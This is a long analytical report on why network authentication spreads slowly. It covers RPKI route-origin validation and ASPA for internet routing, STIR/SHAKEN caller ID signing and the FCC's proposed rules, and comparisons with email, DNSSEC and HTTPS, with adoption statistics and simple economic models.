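Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, publishes the most widely quoted adoption figures. It found ROAs for 67.16% of announced prefixes on 26 July 2026, according to Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (2026). That was below the record of 67.43% four weeks earlier, because the number of announced prefixes had grown faster than the number with ROAs.

Other counts are similar. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific registry, covers IPv4, the older and still more common address format. It counts only prefixes whose announcements pass the check, as seen from Japan, and put their share at 66.6% on 20 June. Figures in APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) work out to 55.3% a year earlier, so coverage is rising quickly. For the newer format, IPv6, APNIC's *IPv6 Routing Table Report* (2026) shows 80.3%, compared with 73.5% in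 Hurricane Electric's data.

The US government's monitor, NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI*, instead counts pairs of a prefix and the network announcing it, so a prefix that two networks announce is counted twice. Schulmann and Vogel quote its figure as more than 55% in April 2025.

All these figures measure signing. Checking is harder to measure because outsiders can't see how a network configures its routers. In *RoVista*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether machines in over 28,000 networks could exchange traffic with addresses reachable only through invalid announcements. They classed 12.3% of the networks as fully protected and found that 36.2% never filtered invalid routes. The rest had partial protection.

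People still quote the 12.3% figure in 2026, although the measurements ended in September 2023. The figure also includes networks that do no checking themselves but whose providers filter for them. *SoK* (2024), a review of research on RPKI security, notes that the measurement method depends on a counter in internet traffic that few machines still use.

*RoVista+* (Chung, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, separates the two kinds of protection. The team announced its own addresses, gave different validators different ROAs for them, and watched which networks lost contact. Of 21,827 networks, 2,942 were protected, and only 1,127 of those did the checking themselves.

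| What the figure counts | Share | Measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced prefixes with a ROA | 67.2% | July 2026 | Hurricane Electric, in Ipregistry |
| IPv4 prefixes that pass the check | 66.6% | June 2026 | APNIC |
| Networks with an ASPA record | 2.5% | July 2026 | Hurricane Electric, in Ipregistry |
| Networks fully protected by ROV | 12.3% | 2021 to 2023 | Li and colleagues |
| Networks protected by ROV, newer method | 13.5% | Since May 2025 | Chung |
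| Networks that run ROV themselves | 5.2% | Since May 2025 | Chung |

Other estimates of ROV adoption are higher. Schulmann and Vogel cite RoVista's running data, which put it at almost 30% of networks in 2025. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) reports that 26.6% of the points its research arm tests from had ROV, ranging from 61.3% in North America to 13.2% in the Asia-Pacific.

A count of networks also gives a village internet provider the same weight as Comcast. When Comcast's filters rejected Chung's test route, 94 networks lost contact at the same moment. SIDN, the registry for Dutch web addresses, argues in *Adoption of RPKI/ROV security protocol progressing very quickly* that almost every company carrying a lot of traffic now uses ROV, so adoption by small networks matters less. This seems largely right, but Li and colleagues found that some networks that filter invalid routes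 still accept them from paying customers, since rejecting them could cost the network money. Filtering with that exception might not have stopped Pakistan Telecom's route, because Pakistan Telecom was a paying customer of PCCW.

Networks have only just started to adopt ASPA. Job Snijders, a routing engineer writing for APNIC (2026), counted 87 networks with ASPA records at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later, and Hurricane Electric's July figure corresponds to 2,229. In January 2026 the IETF had not finished the standard, and Snijders hoped it would be published late that year. Some operators started using ASPA without waiting for the standard. In *Hurricane Electric now supports ASPA for route filtering*, the carrier announced that it applies ASPA when it builds the filters for all its customers and peers.

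### What the checks stop

In both the 1997 and 2008 incidents, a network named itself as the origin of someone else's addresses. Today, a network that uses ROV would reject such an announcement if the address holder had signed a ROA. Madory and Snijders, in *Exploring the Latest RPKI ROV Adoption Numbers*, call ROV the best defense against accidents of this kind.

Some indirect evidence suggests that routing mistakes now spread less far. Chung reports that the original RoVista method once had 40 to 50 usable invalid prefixes for its tests and now has around five, and attributes the drop to wider filtering. Tian and colleagues traced IPv6 traffic and found that when an acceptable route existed alongside the invalid one, fewer than 10% of their traces led only toward the invalid origin. Neither result compares outages before and after RPKI, which would be the better test.

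The holder also has to sign in advance. According to Chung, a new ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to affect routing. If YouTube had signed one when it reacted in 2008, much of the world might not have started rejecting the false route until after PCCW withdrew it.

Servillo and colleagues accept that origin validation has worked but object that it covers only a small part of the problem. They sort routing attacks into eight classes and conclude that four have "no cryptographic answer at all". These four are floods of route changes, floods of needlessly small address blocks, manipulation of the settings networks use to rank routes, and malformed announcements that break connections between routers.

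On 20 May 2025, a network in the Asia-Pacific region sent out a malformed announcement with one corrupted optional field. Some manufacturers' routers discarded the field, others passed it on, and routers made by Arista reset their connections. Within ten seconds the routing system had produced more than 150,000 updates, and connections were dropping at Starlink, Disney and other companies. No one had made a false claim about an address, so a ROA, a BGPsec signature or an ASPA list would have made no difference.

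A network can also flood others with small address blocks that it has the right to announce. The holder of one large IPv6 allocation may announce over half a million blocks, more than twice the number now in the whole IPv6 table. Operators defend themselves by capping how many routes they accept from a neighbor. If an operator sets its cap too high, other networks can suffer, and they have no way to check the cap.

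Servillo and colleagues also expect attackers to move toward the unprotected classes as hijacking gets harder. They argue this from ordinary economics and give no evidence that it has happened. They concede that nearly every incident in these classes could have an innocent explanation and that they may be overstating the risk. On the evidence so far, RPKI has made one common and damaging kind of mistake less dangerous. Nobody has a good estimate of how much harm the other classes do.

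### New things to depend on

RPKI also created new points of failure. A registry that signs a wrong record can cause every validating network to drop a customer's genuine routes, and most customers leave the signing to the registry. ARIN, the North American registry, reports that 98% of the 8,403 organizations registered for its RPKI service in early 2026 use the version that ARIN hosts. The rest run their own certificate authority, and some also publish their own records. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) found wide differences in how the servers that publish RPKI records are run, and concluded that some practices put the records' availability at risk.

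The software is also concentrated, with only three widely used validators by Schulmann and Vogel's count. They cite earlier work that found 18 vulnerabilities in such programs, and they blame these flaws on the complexity of the older certificate systems that RPKI built on to speed up its development. Of the networks that Chung found doing their own checking, 52% rely on a single validator server, although IETF guidance recommends several.

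If that server fails for long enough, the routers no longer have current ROAs. They then classify announcements they would have marked invalid as "not found", and the network accepts them. Its customers stay online and probably notice nothing, but the network is again accepting whatever its neighbors announce.

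## What did signing caller ID achieve, and what did it leave open?

Phone numbers have registered holders, as internet addresses do, but a caller can show a number that belongs to somebody else. The caller's equipment or phone company fills in the caller ID when it sets up the call. The other companies on the route cannot reject every call whose displayed number differs from the number of the line it comes from, because some of these calls are legitimate. A business with fifty desk phones usually wants customers to see its main number. Some businesses also get their numbers from one phone company and make calls through another, which has no record of who holds the number. Usually only the phone companies nearest the caller know the caller well enough to judge whether it may show a given number.

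The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, now requires phone companies to pass that knowledge along in signed form, under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. STIR, from the IETF, defines how to sign a caller ID. SHAKEN, from the telecom standards body ATIS and an industry group called the SIP Forum, defines how phone companies put STIR into practice. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing new rules, describes in detail how the system works and where it is failing.

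### What the signer vouches for

Suppose a dental clinic calls a patient and shows its main number. The clinic's phone company creates a digital record containing that number, the company's name, and a level (A, B or C) for how much the company knows about the caller. It signs the record with its private key and attaches it to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key. Carriers in the middle pass the record on. The patient's phone company fetches the public key, checks the signature, and can use the result when deciding whether to block the call or label it as likely spam.

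The level is an attestation, and each one has a definition:

- **Level A (full):** The signing company put the call onto the internet-based phone network, has a direct, authenticated relationship with a customer it can identify, and has verified that this customer is associated with the number.
- **Level B (partial):** The company put the call onto the network and knows the customer, but has not verified the customer's link to the number.
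- **Level C (gateway):** The company has no relationship with the caller. A carrier that brings a call in from abroad would use this level.

A legitimate call can easily receive a level B or C signature. If the clinic rents its number from one company and dials out through another, the second company would normally sign at level B. If the clinic buys its phone service from a reseller, the company that signs may know the reseller but not the clinic. The FCC calls both situations a "knowledge gap".

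The standard lets each phone company decide what counts as verifying a customer's link to a number, and warns only that the company's reputation may depend on how careful it is. In 2024 the FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given level A to 3,978 spoofed robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded message) in which an AI-generated voice imitated President Biden. Lingo had relied on its customer's general assurance that the customer was entitled to use the numbers. Because Lingo was a real phone company and had signed the calls itself, a receiving company that checked the signatures would have found nothing wrong.

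A valid signature is therefore good evidence that a particular company vouched for a number at a particular level, and that nobody changed the record afterwards. Its value as evidence about the caller depends on how well that company checked. It is not evidence of the caller's intentions, because a swindler can hold a number legitimately. The consumer group NCLC (2026) pointed out, in comments on an FCC plan to show callers' names on level A calls, that callers can rent numbers for temporary use.

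### Who may sign

A phone company needs a certificate to sign calls. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), an industry-run body founded in 2018 under ATIS, sets the policy on who can have one. It selects a Policy Administrator, currently the firm iconectiv, which checks applicants and issues a token to each company that qualifies. The company presents this token to a certification authority, which issues the certificate. As of April 2026, the Policy Administrator had approved 11 of these authorities, which serve as the system's trust anchors. Certificates expire, and a company needs a valid token each time it gets a new one.

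To get a token, a company must first file a revenue form with the FCC, get an industry company code, and join the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe what they do to prevent illegal calls. The FCC says none of these steps tests whether the applicant is a legitimate business.

By the end of 2025, more than 1,900 companies had permission to sign, according to the STI-GA's annual report (2026). They pay between $450 and $97,500 a year, depending on revenue. The Policy Administrator can end a company's right to sign by revoking its token. In 2025 it revoked the tokens of 99 companies that had not paid their fees and 99 that had not supplied the revenue data used to calculate them. Sixty of these companies later fixed the problem and returned. Another seven lost their tokens after the FCC deleted their database filings.

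A phone company was much more likely to lose its right to sign calls over unpaid fees than over thousands of false attestations. The STI-GA told FCC staff that, on its own initiative, it had never permanently revoked a token except over fees or missing data. It had acted on some complaints about false attestations, but the companies fixed the problem and either kept their tokens or got them back.

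The STI-GA does have reason to be cautious about revoking tokens. When the FCC ordered more than 2,000 filings removed from the database in December 2024, the STI-GA found only 52 companies that might also have to lose their tokens. Most of them kept their tokens because they had a second valid filing under an affiliate's name or quickly filed again. A hasty revocation would have left honest companies unable to sign their customers' calls.

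Many phone companies pay a specialist to sign their calls. The specialist could previously sign with its own certificate, so the signature identified the specialist instead of the company responsible for the call. Under a rule that took effect on 18 September 2025, a company may still hire a specialist, but the company must choose the attestation level itself and have the calls signed with its own certificate (the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025)). The rule ended an arrangement somewhat like Global Title leasing. More than 550 companies joined the signing system in 2025, most of them between June and September.

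### Deadlines, and signatures lost on the way

The IETF published its central standard for signing caller ID in 2018. The following year, Congress passed the TRACED Act, which told the FCC to require signing on internet-based phone networks by 30 June 2021, according to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). Companies with 100,000 lines or fewer originally had until June 2023, but the FCC moved the deadline up to June 2022 for those that sell service over other companies' connections, because it considered them likely sources of illegal robocalls.

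The FCC later extended the duty to carriers in the middle of a call's route. In 2022 it added gateway providers, which bring foreign calls into the country. In 2023 it added the first intermediate carrier to receive an unsigned call from the company that originated it. Resellers that control no network equipment are still exempt. The rollout was quick compared with anything in phone signalling or routing, and the next section explains why.

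However, the law could not make old equipment carry signatures. The signed record travels in a message sent with SIP, the protocol that sets up internet calls. Many older switches set up calls with SS7 instead, and the signature is lost when a call passes through them. If even one carrier in the middle uses such a switch, the patient's phone company may receive the clinic's call with a number but no signature. A later carrier can sign the call again, but only at level C, because it doesn't know the clinic. The TRACED Act exempts these older networks until they can handle SIP. When the FCC asked for comments on how well signing works, eight responses raised this problem, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

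TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) raises the possibility that some phone companies deliberately send calls over older routes, where signatures are lost, to escape accountability while still claiming to comply. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, and other groups have told the FCC that scammers do this to make their calls less likely to be blocked. But carriers commonly use the cheapest available route, whatever equipment is on it, so an honest carrier's calls can lose their signatures in the same way. The FCC is still asking the industry how often each happens.

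### How many calls arrive signed

The most regular figures come from TransNexus, which sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) found that 54.8% of the calls its customers received still had a signature, the highest share it has recorded. TransNexus told the FCC that the share had fallen from 49% in October 2024 to 38% in September 2025, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from March 2026* (2026) put it at 42.7%. Some of the recovery since 2025 could come from a change in the sample, because TransNexus said its data came from "well over a hundred" phone companies in September 2025 and from "hundreds" by the following March.

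Another vendor, TNS (2026), analyzes more than 1.9 billion call events a day from over 150 phone companies and separates carriers by size. Among the seven largest US carriers, about 85% of the traffic between companies was signed, compared with about 20% for all other carriers. The GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* gives 85% and 17.5% for 2025, so small carriers have barely started to catch up. TNS attributes the gap to the cost of replacing old equipment.

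The two vendors count different calls, but their figures are compatible, since a mix of traffic at 85% and traffic at 20% could average 55%. Both sell products that phone companies might buy to make up for signing's weaknesses. That is a reason to treat their conclusions with some care, though the FCC relies on data from both.

The FCC must report to Congress every three years on whether the system works. Its 2022 report found signing effective as designed, but said the benefits depend on phone companies applying the standards properly (FCC, 2024). INCOMPAS and CCA (2025), two trade groups for competitive carriers, note that the report tested whether the technology authenticates caller ID, not whether people get fewer robocalls. The FCC's 2025 report acknowledged that improper attestations were a problem. The May 2026 notice also cites that report as saying that trust in the system can break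 down when some companies apply the technology inconsistently or incorrectly.

### Why a robocall can have the best rating

TransNexus's figures for August 2026 seem at first to show that the levels work:

| Attestation level | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| All calls | 100% | 3.2% |

(The three levels add up to 47.5%, and TransNexus does not explain why this is less than its 54.8% for signed calls.) Level A calls were half as likely to be robocalls as calls in general. But TransNexus also found that the ten signing companies with the highest proportion of robocalls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. In March the figure was 89.8%.

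Both findings can be true because the worst signers account for a small part of all level A traffic. Suppose honest companies sign 980 calls at level A, of which 4 are robocalls, and a crooked company that gives level A to every call signs 20, of which 12 are robocalls. Only 1.6% of the level A calls are then robocalls, even though 60% of the crooked company's calls are. A level A rating is fairly reassuring on a call from an unknown signer but provides very little assurance on a call from one of these ten. A receiving company therefore has to consider the signer's record as well as the level.

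It also can't rely on filtering out the low levels. A level C call is nearly five times as likely to be a robocall as a level A call, but level A calls are more than four times as common. The table implies that out of every 1,000 calls received, about five are level A robocalls and six are level C robocalls.

The low rate at level A also does not show that signing reduced robocalls. Callers who would never have faked a number now get level A too, and their calls would keep the rate low even if signing had stopped no scams.

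Some of these robocalls have a correct attestation because the caller has rented the number, but others have a false one. TNS found level A on 17% of the calls it had confirmed as spoofed. The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally showed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, and more than half had level A or B.

Numbers that nobody holds make a simpler test, because no caller has the right to use them. The FCC quotes TNS figures for early 2025 in which some of the largest carriers gave level A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, and smaller carriers gave it to 57%. TNS's 2026 release gives 1.6% overall, which is hard to reconcile with either figure unless TNS changed what it counts. In any case, the problem extends beyond a few dishonest companies.

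### Tracing a call to its source

Signing has probably helped most with tracing illegal calls. Without a signature, an investigator has to ask the company that delivered the call which company handed it over, then repeat the question with each company back along the route. The Industry Traceback Group, a private consortium under FCC oversight, runs these inquiries, and phone companies have to answer its requests. When a signature survives, the investigator can see immediately which company signed the call. Even a false level A is useful, because the signature still identifies the company that gave it.

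The conferencing company ZipDX, whose chief executive David Frankel campaigns against robocalls, told the FCC that the originating company had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. It also found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analyzed. If that is typical, the companies responsible for most illegal calls are few enough to investigate one by one.

But other phone companies often keep doing business with them. NCLC described SK Teleco, whose scam calls had led to numerous tracebacks. The companies that accepted its traffic heard about these calls repeatedly but kept putting them through. Numeracle, a firm that verifies callers' identities, gave the FCC a plausible reason: originating carriers earn more when they handle more traffic.

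Two rules already in force are meant to counter this. The know-your-upstream-provider rule requires a phone company to take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure the companies handing it calls are not using its network to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. So far the FCC has let each company choose those steps. The second rule forbids a phone company to accept calls directly from any company missing from the Robocall Mitigation Database. The database held over 11,000 filings in July 2026, far more than the number of companies that can sign calls, partly because resellers have to file too.

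Removal from the database is a severe penalty because it cuts a company off from the whole US phone network. The FCC (2026) announced on 2 September that it had removed 14 companies, and gave all other phone companies two days to start blocking calls from those 14. Removal can work even against a company with a valid certificate. But the people behind a removed company can start another one. ACA International complained to the FCC that this keeps happening, and in July 2026 the FCC proposed measures to keep these people from re-entering the database.

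Foreign callers can join the system in the same way. The American Bankers Association told the FCC that most illegal calls start inside the United States because the callers have set up American phone companies, which connect the victim to a scammer overseas. Such a company's signature correctly identifies it as a US member of the system.

### What the FCC wants to change

The FCC's May 2026 notice proposes tightening nearly every part of the system. The changes in the right-hand column below were still proposals when the FCC referred back to them in July. The new duties to investigate upstream companies would start no sooner than 12 months after the FCC publishes final rules.

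| Subject | In force | Proposed in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream companies | Reasonable steps against a high volume of illegal traffic | Set checks and monitoring, aimed at preventing all illegal calls |
| Attestation levels | Follow the industry standard | Levels written into FCC rules, with a ban on willfully false ones |
| Resellers | Exempt from signing | Choose the level for their own customers' calls |
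| Unsigned internet calls | First intermediate carrier signs them | Later carriers block them, except for emergency and other public safety calls |
| Older routes | Allowed | Banned when a company chooses one although it could use a route that keeps the signature |
| STI-GA | Sets its own policies | Must vet applicants, act on evidence of misuse and report every quarter |

A phone company would check an upstream company much as a bank checks a new business customer. It would collect the owners' names and identity documents, confirm that the company's address is a real office, speak to someone in charge, and look for warning signs such as stock photos of supposed staff. It would then watch the company's traffic for suspicious patterns. If the evidence gave it reasonable grounds to think the upstream company was likely to transmit illegal calls, it would have to refuse or end service.

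Under the proposal, a signing company could verify a customer's link to a number for level A in two ways. Either the company assigned the number itself, or the customer presents a delegate certificate from the company that did, showing that the customer may use the number. The certificate would close the knowledge gap, at least in some cases, for callers who get their number from one company and dial out through another. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, which was enough for Lingo, would no longer count.

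The plan for resellers is harder to assess. A reseller usually knows the caller better than the signing company does, so its judgment should produce more accurate levels. But the FCC recognizes that the signing company might then have to give level A to a caller it knows nothing about. If it did so under its own certificate, receiving companies could no longer tell whose knowledge the attestation is based on. The FCC is considering two solutions, delegate certificates and requiring resellers to get their own signing certificates.

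Small companies object that they may be unable to comply. WISPA, a trade association for small internet providers, told the FCC that resellers can't implement signing on networks they don't control, and the FCC now agrees that these resellers need the exemption. INCOMPAS argued in 2023 that many companies would struggle to get the industry code needed for a token. The FCC replies that it knows of no barrier and that responsible companies already do much of what it proposes. It thinks the largest costs would fall on companies that have neglected their existing duties. It has also asked what the rules would cost small companies and whether a large company could use them as an excuse to cut off a competitor.

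Convo, which relays calls between deaf people using sign language and people using ordinary phones, gave the FCC an example of how honest callers could suffer. Its phone carrier intended to sign its users' calls at level C, and Convo says it is not eligible for a token to sign them itself. It fears that other companies will block these calls or mark them as spam. This would hurt Convo's users more as phone companies rely more on attestation levels. The FCC is considering a special extension for such services, a change to the token rules, or automatic level A ratings, which it worries scammers could exploit.

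The proposed blocking rule would also give dishonest companies a reason to avoid internet connections. Carriers would have to block an unsigned call that arrived over the internet, but would give one from an older network a level C signature and send it on. The proposed ban on choosing older routes would apply only to a company that could have used a better one. As the FCC recognizes, a company could comply with both rules by giving up its internet connections. The FCC proposed separate rules for authenticating calls on older networks in April 2025, but had not settled them by May 2026.

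## Why did authentication take decades to spread?

Phone and internet engineers had designed authentication methods long before most networks used them. Three other systems that connect separate organizations had the same problem, and two have largely solved it.

In email, as with caller ID, the sender's computer fills in the "From" address. The IETF published three standards that work together against forged addresses. SPF lets a company list the servers that may send its mail, and DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC links those two checks to the address the reader sees and lets the company publish instructions for handling mail that fails.

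The Domain Name System (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as example.com into a numerical internet address, and DNSSEC adds signatures that expose forged entries. HTTPS encrypts web pages in transit and requires a site to prove, with a certificate, that it controls the name in the browser's address bar.

The timeline below uses dates and figures from three works. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes how HTTPS began. *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024) tracks the carriers that reject invalid routes. *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (IPinfo, 2026) has recent figures for signed routes.

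| System | First known abuse | First standard | First mandate or strong push | Adoption now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone signalling | 2008, demonstration (Engel); January 2017, thefts (*Süddeutsche Zeitung*) | 2003, Diameter (IETF) | March 2024, first deadlines (UK security code) | April 2026, Diameter's protections largely unused (Citizen Lab) |
| Routing | April 1997, by accident (Bono) | 2012, RPKI (IETF) | By 2022, nearly all the largest carriers reject invalid routes (Madory) | September 2026, 70.3% of prefixes pass the check (IPinfo) |
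| Caller ID | By 2010, when Congress banned deceptive spoofing (Truth in Caller ID Act) | 2018, STIR (IETF) | June 2021, signing deadline (FCC) | August 2026, 54.8% of calls arrive signed (TransNexus) |
| Email | By 2003, when Congress banned false sender details (CAN-SPAM Act) | 2006, SPF; 2007, DKIM; 2015, DMARC (IETF) | February 2024, rules for bulk senders (Google and Yahoo) | 2024, unauthenticated mail to Gmail down 65% (Google) |
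| DNSSEC | July 1997, diverted web traffic (US prosecution of Eugene Kashpureff) | January 1997 (IETF) | August 2008, order to sign .gov (US government) | 2024, about a third of users have lookups checked (APNIC Labs) |
| HTTPS | February 1994, passwords captured from unencrypted connections (CERT) | 1999, TLS (IETF) | By 2006, card companies' rules for shops (Ozment and Schechter) | 2025, 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome (Google) |

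The figures in the last column measure different things, so only large differences between them are meaningful. DNSSEC had a standard two years before TLS, the encryption that HTTPS uses, but is now far behind it in adoption, so an early start evidently wasn't enough.

### Six reasons to wait

*Security Protocol Failures*, an article in the IETF Journal, argues that the reasons for such failures "are not primarily technical" and attributes much of the problem to economics. The history of these six systems mostly supports this.

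An operator that pays to sign its outgoing signalling messages mainly protects other operators' customers, because the signatures let those operators detect messages forged in its name. Its own customers become safer only when the other operators sign too. This helps explain why operators bought Diameter equipment but left its protections off. The incentives were similar in the German bank thefts, where phone operators would have paid for better security but the losses fell on banking customers.

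Ozment and Schechter compare each organization's cost of adopting with its benefit, which depends on who else has adopted. The total benefit can exceed the total cost even when some adopters lose money. Those who gain could in principle pay those adopters to adopt, but the gains are usually spread across so many people, in such small amounts, that nobody can collect the payment.

**Early adopters gain little.** In one of Ozment and Schechter's formulas, each adopter's benefit rises with the logarithm of the number of adopters. If M is the benefit once everyone has adopted, and x is the share that has adopted, each adopter gets ln(1 + (e^M − 1)x). Adopting is worth its cost c once x passes (e^c − 1)/(e^M − 1).

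If M is 3 and adoption costs 1, in arbitrary units, adopting is worth the cost once 9% of organizations have adopted. If it costs 2, the threshold is 33%. Below the threshold, each organization does better by waiting, although all would gain if they adopted together.

A protocol can spread without waiting for widespread adoption if it is useful inside a single organization. SSH, which lets staff log in to remote computers securely, spread easily because a company got nearly the full benefit by switching its own machines. By contrast, a network that adopts signed routing paths alone gets almost none of the benefit. Lychev, Goldberg and Schapira (2013), in *BGP Security in Partial Deployment*, simulated attacks on a map of 39,056 networks to measure how much path signing would help before everyone used it. In each attack, one network falsely claimed a direct connection to the target. The researchers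 assumed that origin checks were already in place and counted how many networks still chose a genuine route.

On average, at least 60% of networks chose the real path without any path signing, largely because the false path was one step longer. How much protection signing could add depended on how operators ranked security against cost and path length. In a survey of 100 operators, 41% said they would rank security below both, 20% between the two, and 10% first. The rest did not answer.

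| Where operators rank security | Share of operators | Most networks that could avoid the attack | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below cost and path length | 41% | 75% | 15 points |
| Below cost, above path length | 20% | 89% | 29 points |
| First | 10% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 40 points |

These limits hold for any choice of adopters, and realistic sets of adopters would usually get less protection than the limits allow. Under the most popular policy, a network with a secure route will abandon it for a false one that looks shorter or cheaper. Lychev and colleagues call this a protocol downgrade attack, and found that it made signing by the very largest carriers almost useless. Operators therefore had good reason to wait, and would continue to as long as they ranked routes this way.

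**Rejecting unsigned traffic loses customers.** Ozment and Schechter give the example of Bob, who checks signatures on his email and gets an unsigned message from Alice. The message is a forgery if Alice signs all her mail, but it may well be real if she has never signed any, and Bob cannot tell which is the case. Accepting unsigned mail leaves him with little protection, while rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who hasn't started signing.

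A recipient needs a reliable way to learn whether a sender signs its messages. Ozment and Schechter proposed publishing that fact in DNSSEC records, and RPKI and DMARC publish similar information. With RPKI, a network can reject an announcement that contradicts a route origin authorization (ROA) and still accept routes to addresses that have no ROA.

The remaining obstacle is that rejecting invalid routes can block legitimate traffic. Schulmann and Zhao (2025), in *Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI*, estimate that about 79% of the invalid routes seen each day are harmless conflicts, such as a customer announcing part of its provider's address block after the provider signed only for itself. A network that rejects these routes loses legitimate traffic and the revenue from it. The exact share is uncertain because the estimate relies on a machine-learning classifier built for a system that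 exempts such routes from rejection. But Tian and colleagues found a matching pattern in real traffic: where no acceptable route existed, addresses with an innocent explanation for the conflict stayed reachable from far more places than addresses without one. The researchers suggest that operators keep passing on some invalid routes to avoid cutting people off.

**Old equipment stays in service.** Caller ID signatures disappear when a call passes through an older switch. The carrier that owns the switch may serve neither the caller nor the person called, so replacing it would mostly help other companies' customers. DNSSEC had a similar problem. In 2006 VeriSign, which runs .com, kept the records for 40 million domain names in its servers' memory, and signatures for all of them would probably not have fit. Engineers were changing the standard so that VeriSign could sign records only for the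 names that had adopted DNSSEC.

**Some firms earn money from abuse.** A phone company that leases out Global Titles collects rent, and a carrier that originates robocalls gets paid for the traffic. Making security cheaper will not persuade these firms, because even free security would reduce their income. The GSMA's voluntary code on leasing faced this problem, and Ofcom resorted to banning the practice.

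**No authority spans borders.** Ofcom's ban applies only within its jurisdiction, and American caller ID deadlines do not bind foreign phone companies. In routing, five regional registries each set their own terms. North American organizations that received their addresses before the registries existed must sign a legal agreement with ARIN to publish ROAs there. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) found that large address blocks belonging to the US Defense Department and the Department of Agriculture lacked the necessary agreements.

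ARIN also asks the networks that check its records to accept a long contract, and some refuse. Madory suspects this is why an invalid test route with an ARIN record spread slightly further than one with a European record.

Gouda and colleagues studied what still keeps organizations from signing. One obstacle is a lack of awareness. ROAs covered 79% of the prefixes announced by internet providers, but only 27% of those announced by academic institutions and 21% of those announced by government bodies, whose staff are less likely to attend the meetings where engineers discuss routing. Another obstacle is planning, because some of the largest carriers have lent parts of their address blocks to customers, who announce those parts themselves. A carrier that signs for the whole block without consulting these customers can knock them offline, and carriers told the researchers that consulting customers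 slows them down considerably.

Even so, much of the remaining work looked easy. About 47% of the unsigned IPv4 prefixes and 71% of the unsigned IPv6 prefixes had no such complications. If just ten organizations signed their easy prefixes, IPv4 coverage would rise from 57.3% to 61.2%. A similar group of ten would raise IPv6 coverage from 63.4% to 75.3% by doing the same. China Mobile ranked first in both groups.

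### How much does partial adoption protect?

In a simple model where senders and receivers pair up at random, if a share s of senders sign and a share v of receivers check, about s × v of exchanges are both signed and checked. Li and colleagues reported in 2023 that checking fully protected 12% of networks. With 67% of prefixes signed, the model gives 0.67 × 0.12, or about 8%.

A second model covers signatures that must pass through several network segments. If each of n segments independently preserves a signature with probability q, a fraction qⁿ of the signatures arrive. When four carriers in a row each preserve 90% of signatures, only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, arrive, so about a third are lost even though each carrier is fairly reliable.

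Both models help explain why partial adoption disappoints, but they give poor estimates for real networks. The 8% figure treats every network as an equal and separate receiver. In practice, a few very large carriers connect most of the others, and when one of them rejects a false route, it doesn't pass that route on to its customers. If only 12% of networks stopped invalid routes, those routes should still reach most of the routers that send data to public monitoring projects. But IPinfo found that a typical valid prefix reached 596 of these routers and a typical invalid one reached only two.

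That comparison exaggerates the effect of filtering, because some invalid routes were probably never meant to leave the network that made them. Madory therefore excludes routes seen by fewer than ten monitoring points. The remaining invalid routes reached an average of 62.5 monitoring points in April 2024, down from 82.5 at the start of 2022. In January 2024, a hacker broke into the registry account of the phone company Orange España and changed its RPKI settings so that many of its genuine routes became invalid. One of those routes dropped to less than 20% of its usual reach, which is more direct evidence that many networks check whether routes are valid.

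The model for signatures in transit goes wrong for a similar reason, since old equipment is concentrated on certain routes. If a tenth of all segments lose signatures, but all of them lie on the same tenth of routes, then 90% of signatures arrive rather than the 66% the model predicts. Signatures arrive much more often than average on calls between customers of the largest American carriers, and much less often on calls through small carriers.

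Large carriers do not protect everyone behind them, however. A network can reject a false route and still lose its traffic to the hijacker. Suppose a bank's internet provider rejects a false claim to part of a university's addresses, but the next carrier on the way to the university accepts it. The provider's routing tables contain only the genuine route, so nothing in them looks wrong. But when the provider hands the bank's traffic to that carrier, the carrier delivers it to the hijacker.

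Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era*, worked out how often this could happen. They modeled routes among 77,600 networks, of which they treated 7,275 as checking, and considered every combination of victim, target and hijacker. An attempt to steal a smaller piece of someone's address block had these chances of diverting a given victim's traffic:

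| | No network checks | Checking as of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Victim can see the false route | About 99% | 41.9% |
| Victim cannot see it | 0% | 14.1% |
| Total | About 99% | 56.0% |

Partial checking therefore prevented many hijacks, but it hid about a quarter of the remaining ones from their victims. Chen and colleagues stress that every hidden hijack in their model would also have been possible without ROV, only easier to notice. For hijacks of a whole block, the hidden risk was 0.2%.

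They also found 110 real cases over two months in early 2025. Of these, 67 looked like careless network management. The other 43 had no such explanation, but they weren't necessarily deliberate. In one case, the African carrier SEACOM rejected a false route to an address block belonging to SingNet in Singapore. Traffic that SEACOM sent through the Italian carrier TI Sparkle could still be misdirected, because TI Sparkle had accepted the route.

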